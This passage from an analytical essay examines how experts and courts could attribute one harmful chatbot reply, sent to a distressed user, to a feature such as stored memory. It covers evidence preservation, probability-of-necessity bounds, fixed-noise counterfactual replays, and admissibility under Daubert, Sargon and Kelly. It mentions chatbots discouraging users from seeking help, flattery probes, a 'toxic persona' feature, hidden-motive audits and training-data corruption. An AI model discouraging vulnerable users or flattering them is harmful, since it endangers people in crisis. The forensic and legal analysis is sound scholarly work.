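Two replies in the same conversation can come from different models. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages to another model, one message at a time, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. The user's question about a crisis line at turn 59 is the kind of message that might trigger such a switch. If it did, R came from a model that wrote none of the other replies, and an expert who replayed turn 60 on GPT-4o would be testing the wrong model.

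The software around a model can also fail. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks kept it from selecting the most likely tokens. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An expert who ran the correct weights on working software would not have reproduced the problem and might have concluded that the user had invented it.

Open models can also be hard to reproduce, because anyone can serve them and each provider may run them differently. When evaluators compared companies that offered the model Kimi K2, some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on rough measures of how the model used tools. A family whose relative used an open model through a small provider would need to find out how that provider ran it, not just download the public weights.

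### What the developer has to keep

Reproducing R word for word requires far more than measuring how often replies like it occur:

| Item | Needed to reproduce R exactly | Needed to measure the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Full context, including the system prompt and inserted memories | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Routing rules and safety filters | Yes | Yes, if they affected turn 60 |
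| Seed | Yes | No |
| Serving software | The same version | One that calculates with similar precision |
| Hardware | The same type of chip | Any suitable chip |
| Number and length of the other requests in each batch | Yes, unless the service used a repeatable method | No |

A developer that has lost the seed and the batch records can still run a useful replay. If it has lost the weights or the context, the expert has to use a substitute.

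If a version's weights are lost, the best substitutes are probably the versions before and after it. If the memory feature quadrupled the rate of discouraging replies in both the March and May versions of a chatbot, it very likely had some effect in April too. This inference is weaker if a version in between behaved unusually, as GPT-4o did for a few days in April 2025. The expert could look for unusual behavior by testing how well each surviving version predicts the recorded replies.

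A lost context is harder to replace. The transcript contains the visible messages, but the expert would have to guess what the stored note said and whether the service had inserted it at turn 60. Trying several versions of the note would show how much the result depends on the guess.

### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the quickest to disappear to the slowest:

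1. Activations and other temporary data in the chip's memory, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The assembled context, which is usually gone after the request unless the service logs it.
3. Messages in transit between the service, the user and any outside tools.
4. The working memory of the computer that runs the serving software.
5. Logs of requests, replies and routing decisions, if the service keeps any.
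6. Collections of documents that the chatbot searches, which change as people edit them.
7. Records of the chatbot's actions and its saved memories.
8. The weights, including copies from earlier stages of training.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer used it.

The activations disappear first, but an expert with the weights and the context can compute them again, apart from small rounding differences. Losing the context matters more, because nobody can recompute it if the service kept no record of the memories it inserted. The saved note about counsellors may still exist months later, but the user or the chatbot could have changed it since that evening.

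The evidence that lasts longest is also the hardest for a family to reach, because the developer holds it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare what three kinds of investigator can do:

| | Full inside access | Partial access | No inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical investigator | The model's developer | A company that builds a service on another company's model | A regulator or outside expert |
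| What they can collect | Weights, training data, logs and system prompt | Logs, system prompt, stored documents and records of the chatbot's actions | Inputs, outputs, timing and the version name that the service reports |
| What they can test | Whether training or the weights contributed | Whether the parts they control contributed | How the system, or a substitute for it, behaves |
| Confidence in the findings | High | Medium | Low |

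In one example, a financial assistant misbehaves, and its developer connects the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The firm that deployed it finds that a suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The regulator can show harmful behaviour in a substitute model, but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the original model or its input. It then learns that the developer has already updated the original.

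This ranking reflects investigators' access, not their honesty, and the company that the family is suing would have the best access to R. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat findings from methods such as training-data attribution as indications, not automatic proof of a cause, even when the investigator has full access. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their procedure on a body of real investigations.

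A family that sues may get access to evidence that most outside investigators cannot. The family's expert starts with the transcript, but the court can order the developer to produce logs or to let the expert use the model's weights on the developer's own computers. If the developer worries about trade secrets, its staff could run a replay designed by both sides while the family's expert watches.

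### Who has to keep the evidence

A party in California must preserve relevant evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. In Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court (2023), the Court of Appeal held that this means a lawsuit is probable or likely, not just possible. If a party intentionally destroys evidence, jurors may conclude that the evidence would have hurt its case. The rules are more lenient when a company loses electronic information through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. A developer that discarded R's context seconds after producing the reply, before anyone knew of any harm, would probably face no penalty, but it could be penalized for deleting the weights after the family had sued.

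The best-known order to keep chatbot records came from a copyright case. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

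The order left several gaps for a family that wants to replay a conversation. It applied only from the day the judge made it. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, so a chat deleted at the beginning of April could already have been gone. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise (for large organisations), ChatGPT Edu (for universities), or developers who had an agreement that OpenAI would store none of their data. It also concerned outputs, and a log of replies does not necessarily include the system prompt, the inserted memories or the seed, and does not include the weights.

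Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU's AI Act will also require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and providers to keep the logs. But a general chatbot may not count as high-risk, and the Act does not require a verifiable link between a reply and the exact model version that produced it.

The rules on keeping old weights are much less developed. When San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the ChatGPT cases on 3 February 2026, its order paused most proceedings and barred new motions about the exchange of evidence until a judge took over. The order did not mention the weights of GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT ten days later. Retiring a model does not mean deleting it. The Raines had sued almost six months before the retirement, so OpenAI should have known that the weights might be evidence. But after the retirement, ordinary ChatGPT users could no longer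 test even a later version of GPT-4o themselves.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment is voluntary, and a replay needs more than the weights. Storage is not a serious obstacle. The model Anthropic used to demonstrate FlashProve has about 400 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 800 gigabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Keeping old serving software working takes more effort, but a replay that only measures rates can use newer software.

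A family's lawyer should write to the developer as soon as possible and ask it to keep the weights, system prompt, stored memories and routing records for the dates in question, because a request for "the chat logs" could fail to cover any of them.

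## Whether a rate across reruns explains one event

Suppose the developer kept all the records, and an expert has replayed turn 60 thousands of times on the right model version. The replays might produce a harmful reply 12 percent of the time with the memory feature on and 3 percent with it off. But the court has to decide what caused the one reply the user received.

Mechanistic interpretability does not address this question, at least as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the field. They require explanations to be "model-level", meaning that they explain why a network gives each possible next token the probability it does. The definition excludes the surrounding system, including the software that draws a token from those probabilities. They attribute this boundary to the field's history and acknowledge that it is a limitation, because people use the whole system. Even a perfect explanation of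 this kind would account for the 12 percent but not for the result of a particular draw.

Courts have faced the same problem in cases about medicines. Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2014), in *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts*, distinguish the effects of causes, which most science investigates, from the causes of effects, which need their own framing and possibly different data. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give the example of Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, 30 percent of people recovered with aspirin and 12 percent without it. Those figures are all Ann needs to decide whether to take aspirin. If she takes it and recovers, the trial cannot settle whether the aspirin was the reason, because nobody can observe what her headache would have done without it.

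A developer deciding whether to release a memory feature is in Ann's first position, and a court is in her second.

### What two rates imply about one reply

The quantity the court needs is the probability of necessity: the chance that an event that did happen would not have happened without the alleged cause. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how far experimental rates can pin it down. If p₁ is the rate with the alleged cause and p₀ the rate without it, the probability of necessity (PN) lies in this range:

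max(0, (p₁ − p₀) / p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁)

Suppose 1,000 evenings are identical up to the end of turn 59, each with its own random sampling after that. With memory on, 120 of them produce a reply like R. With memory off, 30 do. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same evening, so we don't know how many of the 30 are also among the 120. If all of them are, then 90 of the 120 replies, or 75 percent, depended on the memory feature. If none of them are, all 120 did.

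| Alleged cause | Rate with it | Rate without it | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The memory feature | 12% | 3% | 75% to 100% |
| The lack of an instruction to disregard old notes | 12% | 8% | 33% to 100% |
| The memory feature, in a far more agreeable chatbot | 90% | 60% | 33% to 44% |

The first result meets the civil standard wherever the true figure lies. The second could fall on either side of 50 percent, so the family, which has the burden of proof, would need more evidence. The third falls below the standard throughout. Only 100 of 1,000 evenings have no discouraging reply with memory on, so at least 500 of the 600 that have one with memory off must also have one with it on. At most 400 of the 900 evenings with a discouraging reply when memory is on could therefore have depended on the feature.

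The developer of the worst chatbot in the table has the best defence, but it covers only the memory feature. The family could still blame whatever made the chatbot discourage users 60 percent of the time even without that feature.

For an uncommon reply, the developer has no equivalent defence. If a feature makes a reply more common, the upper limit on the probability that the feature caused it can fall below 50 percent only when the reply appears in more than two thirds of the runs with the feature. When the reply appears in 12 percent of those runs, the two rates alone cannot show that the feature probably was not the cause.

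The developer also cannot argue that if the user's message at turn 15 has a 75 percent chance of being necessary, the memory feature can have at most a 25 percent chance. Dawid and colleagues point out that such probabilities can add up to more than 100 percent, because an event can depend on two things at once.

The choice of event can matter more than any of this. In the earlier count by conversation, the chatbot produced at least one discouraging reply in 98 percent of conversations with memory on and 60 percent with it off. If the event is any discouraging reply that evening, those rates put the probability of necessity between 39 and 41 percent, low enough for the developer to win, whereas the probability is at least 75 percent if the event is the reply at turn 60. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, warn that experts have to make choices like this before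 they can state the question. Here the choice should follow from what the family says led to the harm. If the user gave up on calling anyone because of the reply at turn 60, the event is that reply.

### Replay compared with a drug trial

Replay has one large advantage over most medical evidence. An expert who replays turn 60 uses the same weights and the same 59 earlier messages every time, whereas Ann has to assume that she resembles the people in the trial.

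Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit over a drug shows how trial rates alone can mislead about the cause of a particular death. In the trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it. These rates suggest that the probability of necessity, the chance that a user who died would have lived without the drug, is only 12.5 percent. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. At the trial's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died without the drug, and the 28 non-users who died account for all of them. So every user who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100 percent. The patients' choices provided evidence that the trial lacked, because terminally ill patients had avoided the drug.

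Users who leave a memory feature on probably differ from those who turn it off, so a comparison drawn from the developer's logs could mislead in the same way. In a replay, the expert decides whether memory is on, so the user's habits cannot influence the setting.

The formula assumes exact rates. With 2,000 runs in each batch, sampling error alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3.0 to 5.3 instead of fourfold, so the minimum of 75 percent could be 67 percent. With 100 runs in each batch and the same rates, the minimum could be as low as 14 percent.

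### The doubling rule

If the alleged cause doubles the rate, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ equals one half. In cases about toxic substances, US courts often use the rule of thumb that if exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, it more likely than not caused an exposed person's disease. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a list on the lawyer's blog Schachtman Law, includes Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare (2001). In that case, a federal court in New York excluded an expert's opinion on causation and noted that epidemiological evidence must show a relative risk greater than two to be sufficient.

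Plaintiffs can rely on the rule to prove causation if nothing else distorts the comparison. Tian and Pearl call it a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because the true probability may be well above the minimum. But a court would be wrong to treat a factor below two as disproof. The missing instruction in the table raised the rate by a factor of only 1.5, which is compatible with a probability of necessity of 100 percent. The family might still lose, because it has the burden of proof.

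Another objection is that a rate can miss a change in timing. Suppose a chemical gives people a disease at 60 that they would otherwise have had at 70. Over whole lifetimes the number of cases does not change, so the relative risk is 1, even though the chemical affected every case. Green and colleagues raised this problem in their chapter for judges, and the reporters who drafted the American Law Institute's summary of tort law made a similar point. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes it because epidemiologists can calculate relative risk within particular periods after exposure. Replayed conversations can likewise be compared at a particular turn. If the memory feature only brought forward a discouraging reply that would have come later anyway, a count of whole conversations might hide its effect, but a count at turn 60 would show it.

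### Assumptions that narrow the range

Experts can get a single figure by assuming that the alleged cause never prevents the outcome. For the chatbot, this means assuming that the stored note would never have steered the model away from a discouraging reply on any evening. The probability of necessity then equals its minimum, which is 75 percent for the memory feature and 33 percent for the missing instruction.

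A developer would like this assumption in the second case because it settles an open question in the developer's favour, but it is hard to justify. A note that the user finds counsellors useless might make the model more discouraging on most evenings and more careful on a few. Reruns cannot show whether it does, because that would require the outcomes both with and without the note for the same evening.

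Knowing how a cause works can also narrow the range. In one of Dawid and colleagues' examples, a treatment works only through an intermediate factor. It raises the chance of that factor from 2.5 to 25 percent, and people recover 90 percent of the time with the factor and 10 percent without it. The recovery rates are again 30 percent with treatment and 12 percent without, but the range shrinks from 60–100 percent to 60–76 percent. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens such ranges with only partial knowledge of the causes.

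For a chatbot, the intermediate factor would have to vary from run to run. The activations at the end of turn 59 hardly vary, but the reasoning the model writes before its reply does. In the example, only the top of the range moved, and the bottom does not change even when the factor carries only part of the effect. So if the service did not keep the reasoning behind R, research into how the note usually works would, in this kind of calculation, mostly help the developer, because it could bring the whole range for the missing instruction below 50 percent.

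A court that wants to separate the effect of the memory feature from bad luck has to keep the luck the same when it imagines the feature turned off, or at least not redraw it. With memory off, 97 percent of replies are not like R, so an expert might testify that there is a 97 percent chance that the user would have been spared. Dawid and Musio describe a model that would justify this, in which chance operates afresh in the imagined world, though in their view which things stay the same in that world is "a matter of imagination rather than science". But if the feature did nothing and the rate were 12 percent either way, the same reasoning would give an 88 percent chance that the feature was to blame, because a second draw would probably have gone better.

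Dawid and colleagues end by offering their sympathy to a judge who learns that the probability of causation is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8.

### Keeping the same random numbers

Unlike Ann's luck, a chatbot's luck is a set of computer-generated numbers. Two groups of researchers independently proposed rerunning a model with those numbers held fixed and the context or weights changed. Both use the sampling method described earlier, in which software adds noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Statisticians call this the Gumbel-max method, after the distribution of the noise.

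In the toy example about calling a sister, "Don't" had a probability of 0.2 and won because its noise was high. Suppose that removing a stored note from the context would have lowered that probability to 0.1:

| | "Please" | "Don't" | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, the same in both cases | 0.10 | 1.60 | |
| Score with the note | −0.22 | −1.61 | |
| Total with the note | −0.12 | −0.01 | "Don't" |
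| Score without the note | −0.11 | −2.30 | |
| Total without the note | −0.01 | −0.70 | "Please" |

With this noise and no note, the user would have got "Please". If removing the note had lowered the probability of "Don't" only to 0.19, "Don't" would still have been chosen. This gives a yes-or-no answer about one draw, as the but-for test requires.

Whether reruns can explain one event depends on having the random numbers used to generate the original conversation. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, save the state of the random number generator at every token. The seed alone is not enough to restart partway through a reply, because the generator would apply its first random numbers to later tokens. Saving the states takes little memory, but services do not usually record even the seed.

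In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead draw many sets of noise that would have produced the recorded text and rerun the changed model with each. The result is again a probability rather than a yes or no. In the toy example, half of the noise that produces "Don't" when its probability is 0.2 still produces it when its probability is 0.1, so the probability of necessity is 50 percent. The two rates alone only place it between 50 and 100 percent.

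The method gave the minimum because it never switches to another token unless that token has become more likely relative to the original. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a token that is chosen when its probability is 0.6 and the alternative's is 0.4. If a change makes the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the same token must be chosen again. With two tokens, this amounts to assuming that the alleged cause never prevents the outcome, which is the assumption that favours the developer.

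Other sampling methods produce the same rates but different probabilities of necessity. Suppose "Don't" has a probability of 0.6 with the note and 0.4 without it. Under the Gumbel-max method, the probability of necessity is 33 percent. Another method lists the tokens from most to least likely, draws a number between 0 and 1, and picks the first token if the number is below that token's probability. "Don't" is first on the list with the note and "Please" is first without it, each with a probability of 0.6. Every number that gives "Don't" with the note would give "Please" without it, so the probability of necessity is 100 percent. An expert could not tell the two methods apart even by rerunning each system a million times.

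Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that reruns cannot identify the right method in general, and they defend their choice partly by its long use in research on how people make decisions. A chatbot developer's code could establish how the software drew its tokens, but not whether the same random numbers would have come up with the memory feature off. The request might have reached the server a moment earlier and received a different seed. Holding the random numbers fixed is a reasonable way to define the comparison, but nobody can check it against what would have happened.

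### From one token to a whole reply

Small differences accumulate over a whole reply. Chatzi and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds treasure and loses everyone she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest with the same sampling noise. The new story followed the old one for a while, but then Maeve got her lost love back and the story ended happily. By this test, the name was a but-for cause of the sad ending.

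R might have been different if the user's name in the invented conversation had been different, but no court would hold the developer liable for that. An expert who reports that R changes when the stored note is removed should also try several trivial edits, such as changing the name or deleting a comma. If most of those also change R, the result for the note means very little.

Conversely, an edit aimed at one fact can leave that fact unchanged in many texts. Ravfogel and colleagues edited a model so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris, using noise inferred from the originals. Only 54.6 percent of the new versions placed it in Rome.

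Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that fixing the noise preserves words when it should preserve meaning. In their example, a model playing a game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. When the bear is replaced with a lion, fixing the noise again makes option 2 more likely, but option 2 now means confronting the lion. They propose carrying over the meaning of the choice, in this case caution, which requires only samples from the model. For R, the expert would carry over the fact that the reply was discouraging. This suits a lawsuit better, but someone has to choose the categories, and the result again describes a group of similar replies instead of the exact draw that fixing the noise was meant to capture.

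*Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, uses recovered noise as an adjustable control on how closely the new text follows the old. This is sensible in a writing tool, but an expert witness could set the same control to make R change or to keep it the same.

For now, the bounds are the safer evidence because they hold whatever the sampler does. If the service had saved the original noise, a rerun using that noise would be worth adding.

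### Replies too rare to reproduce

All of this assumes that a reply like R turns up in the reruns. If none appears in 3,000 reruns of turn 60, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, since at that rate there is a 5 percent chance of getting no such reply in 3,000 runs. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit at 95 percent confidence. If neither batch contains a reply like R, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

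A rare reply can still depend on a particular feature, so its rarity doesn't support the argument a developer might make that it was a freak event nobody caused. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 with the memory feature and 1 in 10,000 without it, the probability of necessity is at least 90 percent. The number of rare replies across many conversations is also predictable. If 100,000 conversations a year reached a similar point, about 100 users would receive one.

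Such rates are hard to measure. Suppose the memory feature quadruples the rate, and the family wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the feature at least doubles it. If the rate is 12 percent with the feature and 3 percent without it, about 320 runs in each batch would normally be enough. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 4,000, each batch would need about 40,000 runs. A developer could generate those 80,000 replies, but a person would take almost 2,700 hours to read them at two minutes each.

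An expert with the weights can save some of this work by starting partway through the reply. If the model gives R's opening sentence a probability of 0.004, and a quarter of the replies that continue from it are discouraging, then 1 in 1,000 of all replies would start this way and be discouraging. A few hundred runs could establish this. But the figure is a minimum, because discouraging replies can begin in other ways. A minimum is useful for the batch with memory on, where the family wants to show a high rate. The family also has to show that the rate is low with memory off, and for that the expert would need to cover every likely opening or go back to tens of thousands of full runs.

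## Whether a judge would let a jury hear it

Even if an expert can show that the memory feature made replies like R four times as common, the jury might never hear it. The other side can ask the judge to exclude the testimony as unreliable before the expert testifies. If the judge agrees, a claim that depends on connecting a feature to R will probably fail, because California courts require expert evidence on causal questions this complex.

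As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a jury may hear attribution, a probe reading or a replay as an explanation of a chatbot's reply. Judges settle many disputes over experts in unpublished orders, so a ruling could exist unnoticed. Lawyers have to argue from decisions on other subjects, such as tyres, DNA software and brain scans.

The relevant decisions depend on the court. The coordinated cases against OpenAI are in a state court and follow California's evidence law. The murder-suicide lawsuit before Judge Seeborg, which the Daily Journal reports he also refused to dismiss, follows the Federal Rules of Evidence, even on questions of causation that state law governs. One judge might therefore admit an expert whom the other would exclude.

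### The federal test

Rule 702 lets a qualified expert give an opinion if the party calling the expert shows that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the jury
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
3. the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 2023. Judge Jesse Furman explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that before then, many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Seeborg, held in Engilis v. Monsanto (2025) that the rule contains no presumption in favour of admitting an expert.

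Judges apply the rule using three Supreme Court decisions. Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993) lists questions to consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has gone through peer review, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. None of these is decisive alone. The testimony must also fit the case, meaning it must help answer a question the jury faces.

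In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. The Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony, holding that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999) extended the judge's role to engineers and other technical experts. An expert in that case claimed he could tell by looking at and feeling a burst tyre that a defect was to blame. The Court asked whether he could reliably use that method to find out why this tyre failed, not whether examining tyres is sensible in general. A judge would approach an expert on R in the same way.

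### California's two tests

In California, which never adopted Daubert, the leading case is Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California (2012). A small dental implant company claimed between $220 million and more than $1 billion in lost profits, although it had earned about $100,000 in a year. The state's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the company's expert. A judge must exclude an opinion if the expert relied on material that no expert could reasonably rely on, if the material does not support the reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge may not choose between competing opinions simply because one is more persuasive.

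New scientific techniques face a further test from People v. Kelly (1976), which concerned voiceprints. The party offering the evidence must show that the relevant scientists generally accept the technique, that the witness is qualified to say so, and that the expert followed correct procedures in the case at hand. The prosecution's only expert in Kelly was a police officer and a leading promoter of voiceprints, and the court doubted that he could speak impartially for the scientific community. The same objection could apply to an AI company's interpretability researcher who testifies that scientists generally accept a method the company invented.

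Attribution graphs and probes would very likely count as new techniques under Kelly, but replay has a better chance of avoiding that test. In People v. Webb (1993), the California Supreme Court exempted a laser method for photographing fingerprints because jurors could see the result for themselves. Jurors can also read 4,000 replies, or at least a sample of them. But they can't see whether the expert ran the right model, and California requires the conditions of an experiment to be substantially similar, though not identical, to those of the original event. An expert using a substitute for a lost version would first have to show that it was similar enough.

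Under Kelly, the first appeal on interpretability evidence could also be unusually important, because once a published appellate decision accepts a technique, later trial judges can generally follow it unless scientific opinion changes. Dellefave (2026) expects no such landmark decision for AI evidence in federal court, because each application uses different algorithms and data. Dellefave, a litigator, was summarising the AI chapter in the new edition of the scientific evidence manual for judges.

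### Attribution, probing and replay under each factor

| Factor | Attribution | Probing | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Researchers have planted causes and checked whether the method finds them, mostly in short texts | Researchers have steered models, with mixed results | Either side can repeat the whole experiment |
| Peer review | Some, but Anthropic published its main papers on attribution graphs itself | Some, but AI companies produced much of the leading work | Little that concerns one disputed conversation |
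| Error rate | Known for a few narrow tasks | Known for a few narrow tasks | The expert can measure sampling and scoring errors, but not the effect of missing context |
| Standards | No settled protocol | No settled protocol | None for chatbots, but ordinary rules for controlled experiments apply |
| Acceptance | Researchers use it widely and disagree about what it proves | Researchers use it widely and disagree about what it proves | Scientists accept the logic, though not every design |
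| Fit | Often covers one token or R's exact wording | Shows a state but not its effect, unless the expert also steers | Close, if the expert has the right version and context |

"Has anyone tested it?" could refer to testing the method in general, on this model version, or on this conversation, so the question is harder to answer than it looks. ContextCite's success with planted instructions is good evidence for that use, but a stored note in a sixty-turn conversation is a different problem. Dellefave similarly warns that an error rate from an idealised database may not hold for the local population in a case. In the invented case, that population is distressed people writing long, repetitive messages late at night.

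Federal appeals courts have already applied the Daubert factors to software that estimates how likely it is that a suspect contributed to a mixed DNA sample. MagLaw's *AI Takes the Stand* cites two such cases, United States v. Gissantaner and United States v. Anderson. Courts found the software reliable where they could compare its output with that of other programs, where someone could calculate error rates, and where earlier courts had admitted it. Interpretability evidence has no earlier admissions to support it, but researchers could measure its error rates. Just as a laboratory can test DNA software on mixtures from known people, an engineer can test an interpretability method on conversations built to have a known cause.

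Suppose an independent group prepares 300 long conversations. In 200 of them, a stored note, a system prompt or a training change demonstrably produces the final reply, and in the other 100 none of these has any effect. Analysts who do not know which are which identify the right cause in 170 of the 200 and wrongly blame one of these features in 8 of the 100. The method then misses the cause 15 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 8 percent of the time, and a judge could assess both figures. The closest existing test is probably Anthropic's search for a hidden motive, but an expert would not want to cite its failure rate of at least 85 percent.

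The expert can run a placebo test of replay by comparing two batches that both have the memory feature on. Both should produce the harmful response at the same rate, but by the usual 95 percent standard they will appear to differ in about one in twenty comparisons. This error rate accounts for chance variation in sampling but not for a missing note or a wrong system prompt, which would affect every batch.

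Standards are the weakest factor for all three methods. Without a settled protocol, competent experts can reach incompatible explanations. Researchers have begun to propose standards. Lin and Liu want papers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a standard of evidence for mechanistic claims about models' explanations of themselves, and its design choices were fixed before anyone on the project read the test data. An expert who fixed design choices in advance for R would have a good answer on cross-examination.

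On acceptance, the other side's lawyer could begin with the title of the survey by Sharkey and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A more damaging source is a November 2026 paper in *FALC* by Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, who sorted the questions that arise in criminal investigations of AI systems by whether established techniques can answer them. They report that nobody has yet evaluated the forensic value of methods for explaining a model's output. The results of these methods also have "unquantified uncertainty", which in their view makes them difficult to defend in court. They conclude that investigators need new techniques to link a system's actions to a user's input.

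This passage is a short part of a broad paper and reports no tests of particular methods. Its complaint about uncertainty applies much better to attribution graphs than to replay, where the expert can calculate a margin of error. Still, three forensic researchers and a colleague have published the argument a defence lawyer would want to make, and an expert should expect to hear it quoted.

Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary records, such as audits, test results and version histories, and examining the model itself only as a last resort. When they applied their catalogue to the public file on a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test vehicle, 26 of the 30 pieces of AI-related evidence they listed were policies, documentation and similar records. A family's lawyer could likewise look for the developer's own tests of the memory feature before paying anyone to draw a graph.

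Experts also need to understand their tools. Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that "blind reliance" on an AI tool can lead a judge to exclude an expert's opinion. An expert who uses one language model to label the features of another, or to score 4,000 replies, must be able to explain how the model reached its results or show that they are accurate. This issue has already come up in San Francisco. *Authors*, a report by Mealey's, says that authors there argue their expert's use of a language model for testing easily meets the standard for admissibility, though this is one side's argument and not a ruling.

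### The brain scan in United States v. Semrau

The closest precedent for reading an internal state is a Tennessee fraud case. Prosecutors accused Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided care in nursing homes, of billing for services at too high a rate. Semrau wanted to prove that he had not meant to cheat anyone, so his lawyer hired Steven Laken, whose company sold lie detection by functional MRI, a scan that tracks blood flow in the brain.

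The first scan indicated that Semrau answered one set of billing questions truthfully, but the second indicated that he was deceptive about another set. Laken attributed the second result to fatigue, scanned him again with shorter questions, and got a favourable result. He conceded that he could not say whether Semrau had answered any single question truthfully, only whether he had been truthful on the questions as a whole.

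The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the Sixth Circuit agreed in 2012. Laken had reported laboratory accuracy of 86 to 97 percent, though one later study gave 71 percent. Those figures came from volunteers told to lie, and nobody knew the error rate for people with something real at stake. Semrau was 63, older than the people in the studies, and his third scan departed from Laken's protocol. The courts also relied on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. The defence had arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, and the results served only to make Semrau look honest.

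A flattery probe on R could fail for several of the same reasons. Researchers have mostly tested such probes on short prompts or simulated users, and the probe measures a general condition, not the reason for one sentence. An expert who tried another probe after getting an unhelpful reading would be doing what Laken did. The judge may also worry, as Dellefave suggests, that jurors will assume a computer's output is true.

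But Laken could only compare Semrau's brain activity with other people's. He could not suppress the apparent deception and see whether Semrau's answers changed, and a chatbot allows that kind of experiment. According to Šekrst, before anyone treats a model's statement about itself as evidence, researchers must identify the internal state without relying on the statement it is supposed to explain, then change that state while keeping the prompt fixed. The same standard would suit R. The expert would build the flattery vector from other conversations, then steer turn 60 with the recorded context unchanged. Both sides could repeat this as often as they liked on the same weights, which they could never do with a defendant in a scanner.

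I expect that a judge who followed Semrau's reasoning would exclude a probe reading on its own, but that a reading supported by a successful steering experiment would have a reasonable chance of being admitted.

### What each expert could say

A judge who accepts an expert's method can still limit the opinions the expert draws from it. Under Joiner, the judge can exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great.

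| Evidence | An opinion it could support | An opinion that would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from deleting parts of the context | Removing the stored note made this sentence much less likely | The note is why the chatbot wrote R |
| An attribution graph | Features related to the note contributed to the first discouraging token, and suppressing them lowered its probability | The graph shows everything that produced R |
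| A probe | This feature was active just before R, at a level above its usual range | This feature caused the death |
| A probe with steering at turn 60 | Returning the reading to its usual range made replies like R rarer | The developer trained the chatbot to isolate people |
| A replay | At turn 60, this version produced replies like R four times as often with memory on | Without the memory feature, the user would have called someone |

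The last opinion concerns the user's mind, so an expert in neural networks is not qualified to give it, though a psychiatrist might be. The claim about training fails because, as Staeves and colleagues point out, investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour whether a developer introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident.

A feature's name can suggest an opinion that no witness has stated. OpenAI's researchers called one feature the "toxic persona", a convenient label in a research paper. If an expert tells a jury that the toxic persona was active at turn 60, jurors may take this as a finding about the character of the chatbot or the company. Under Rule 403, or the similar section 352 of California's Evidence Code, a judge could require the expert to describe the feature by the kinds of text that activate it.

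### From many conversations to one

Legal scholars use the term "group to individual" problem for the difficulty of drawing a conclusion about one case from findings about many. Because of this problem, a sound method may still produce an inadmissible opinion. Lu and colleagues found that models drift in therapy-like conversations, but that doesn't establish that the model in this case had drifted before R, or that drift produced R.

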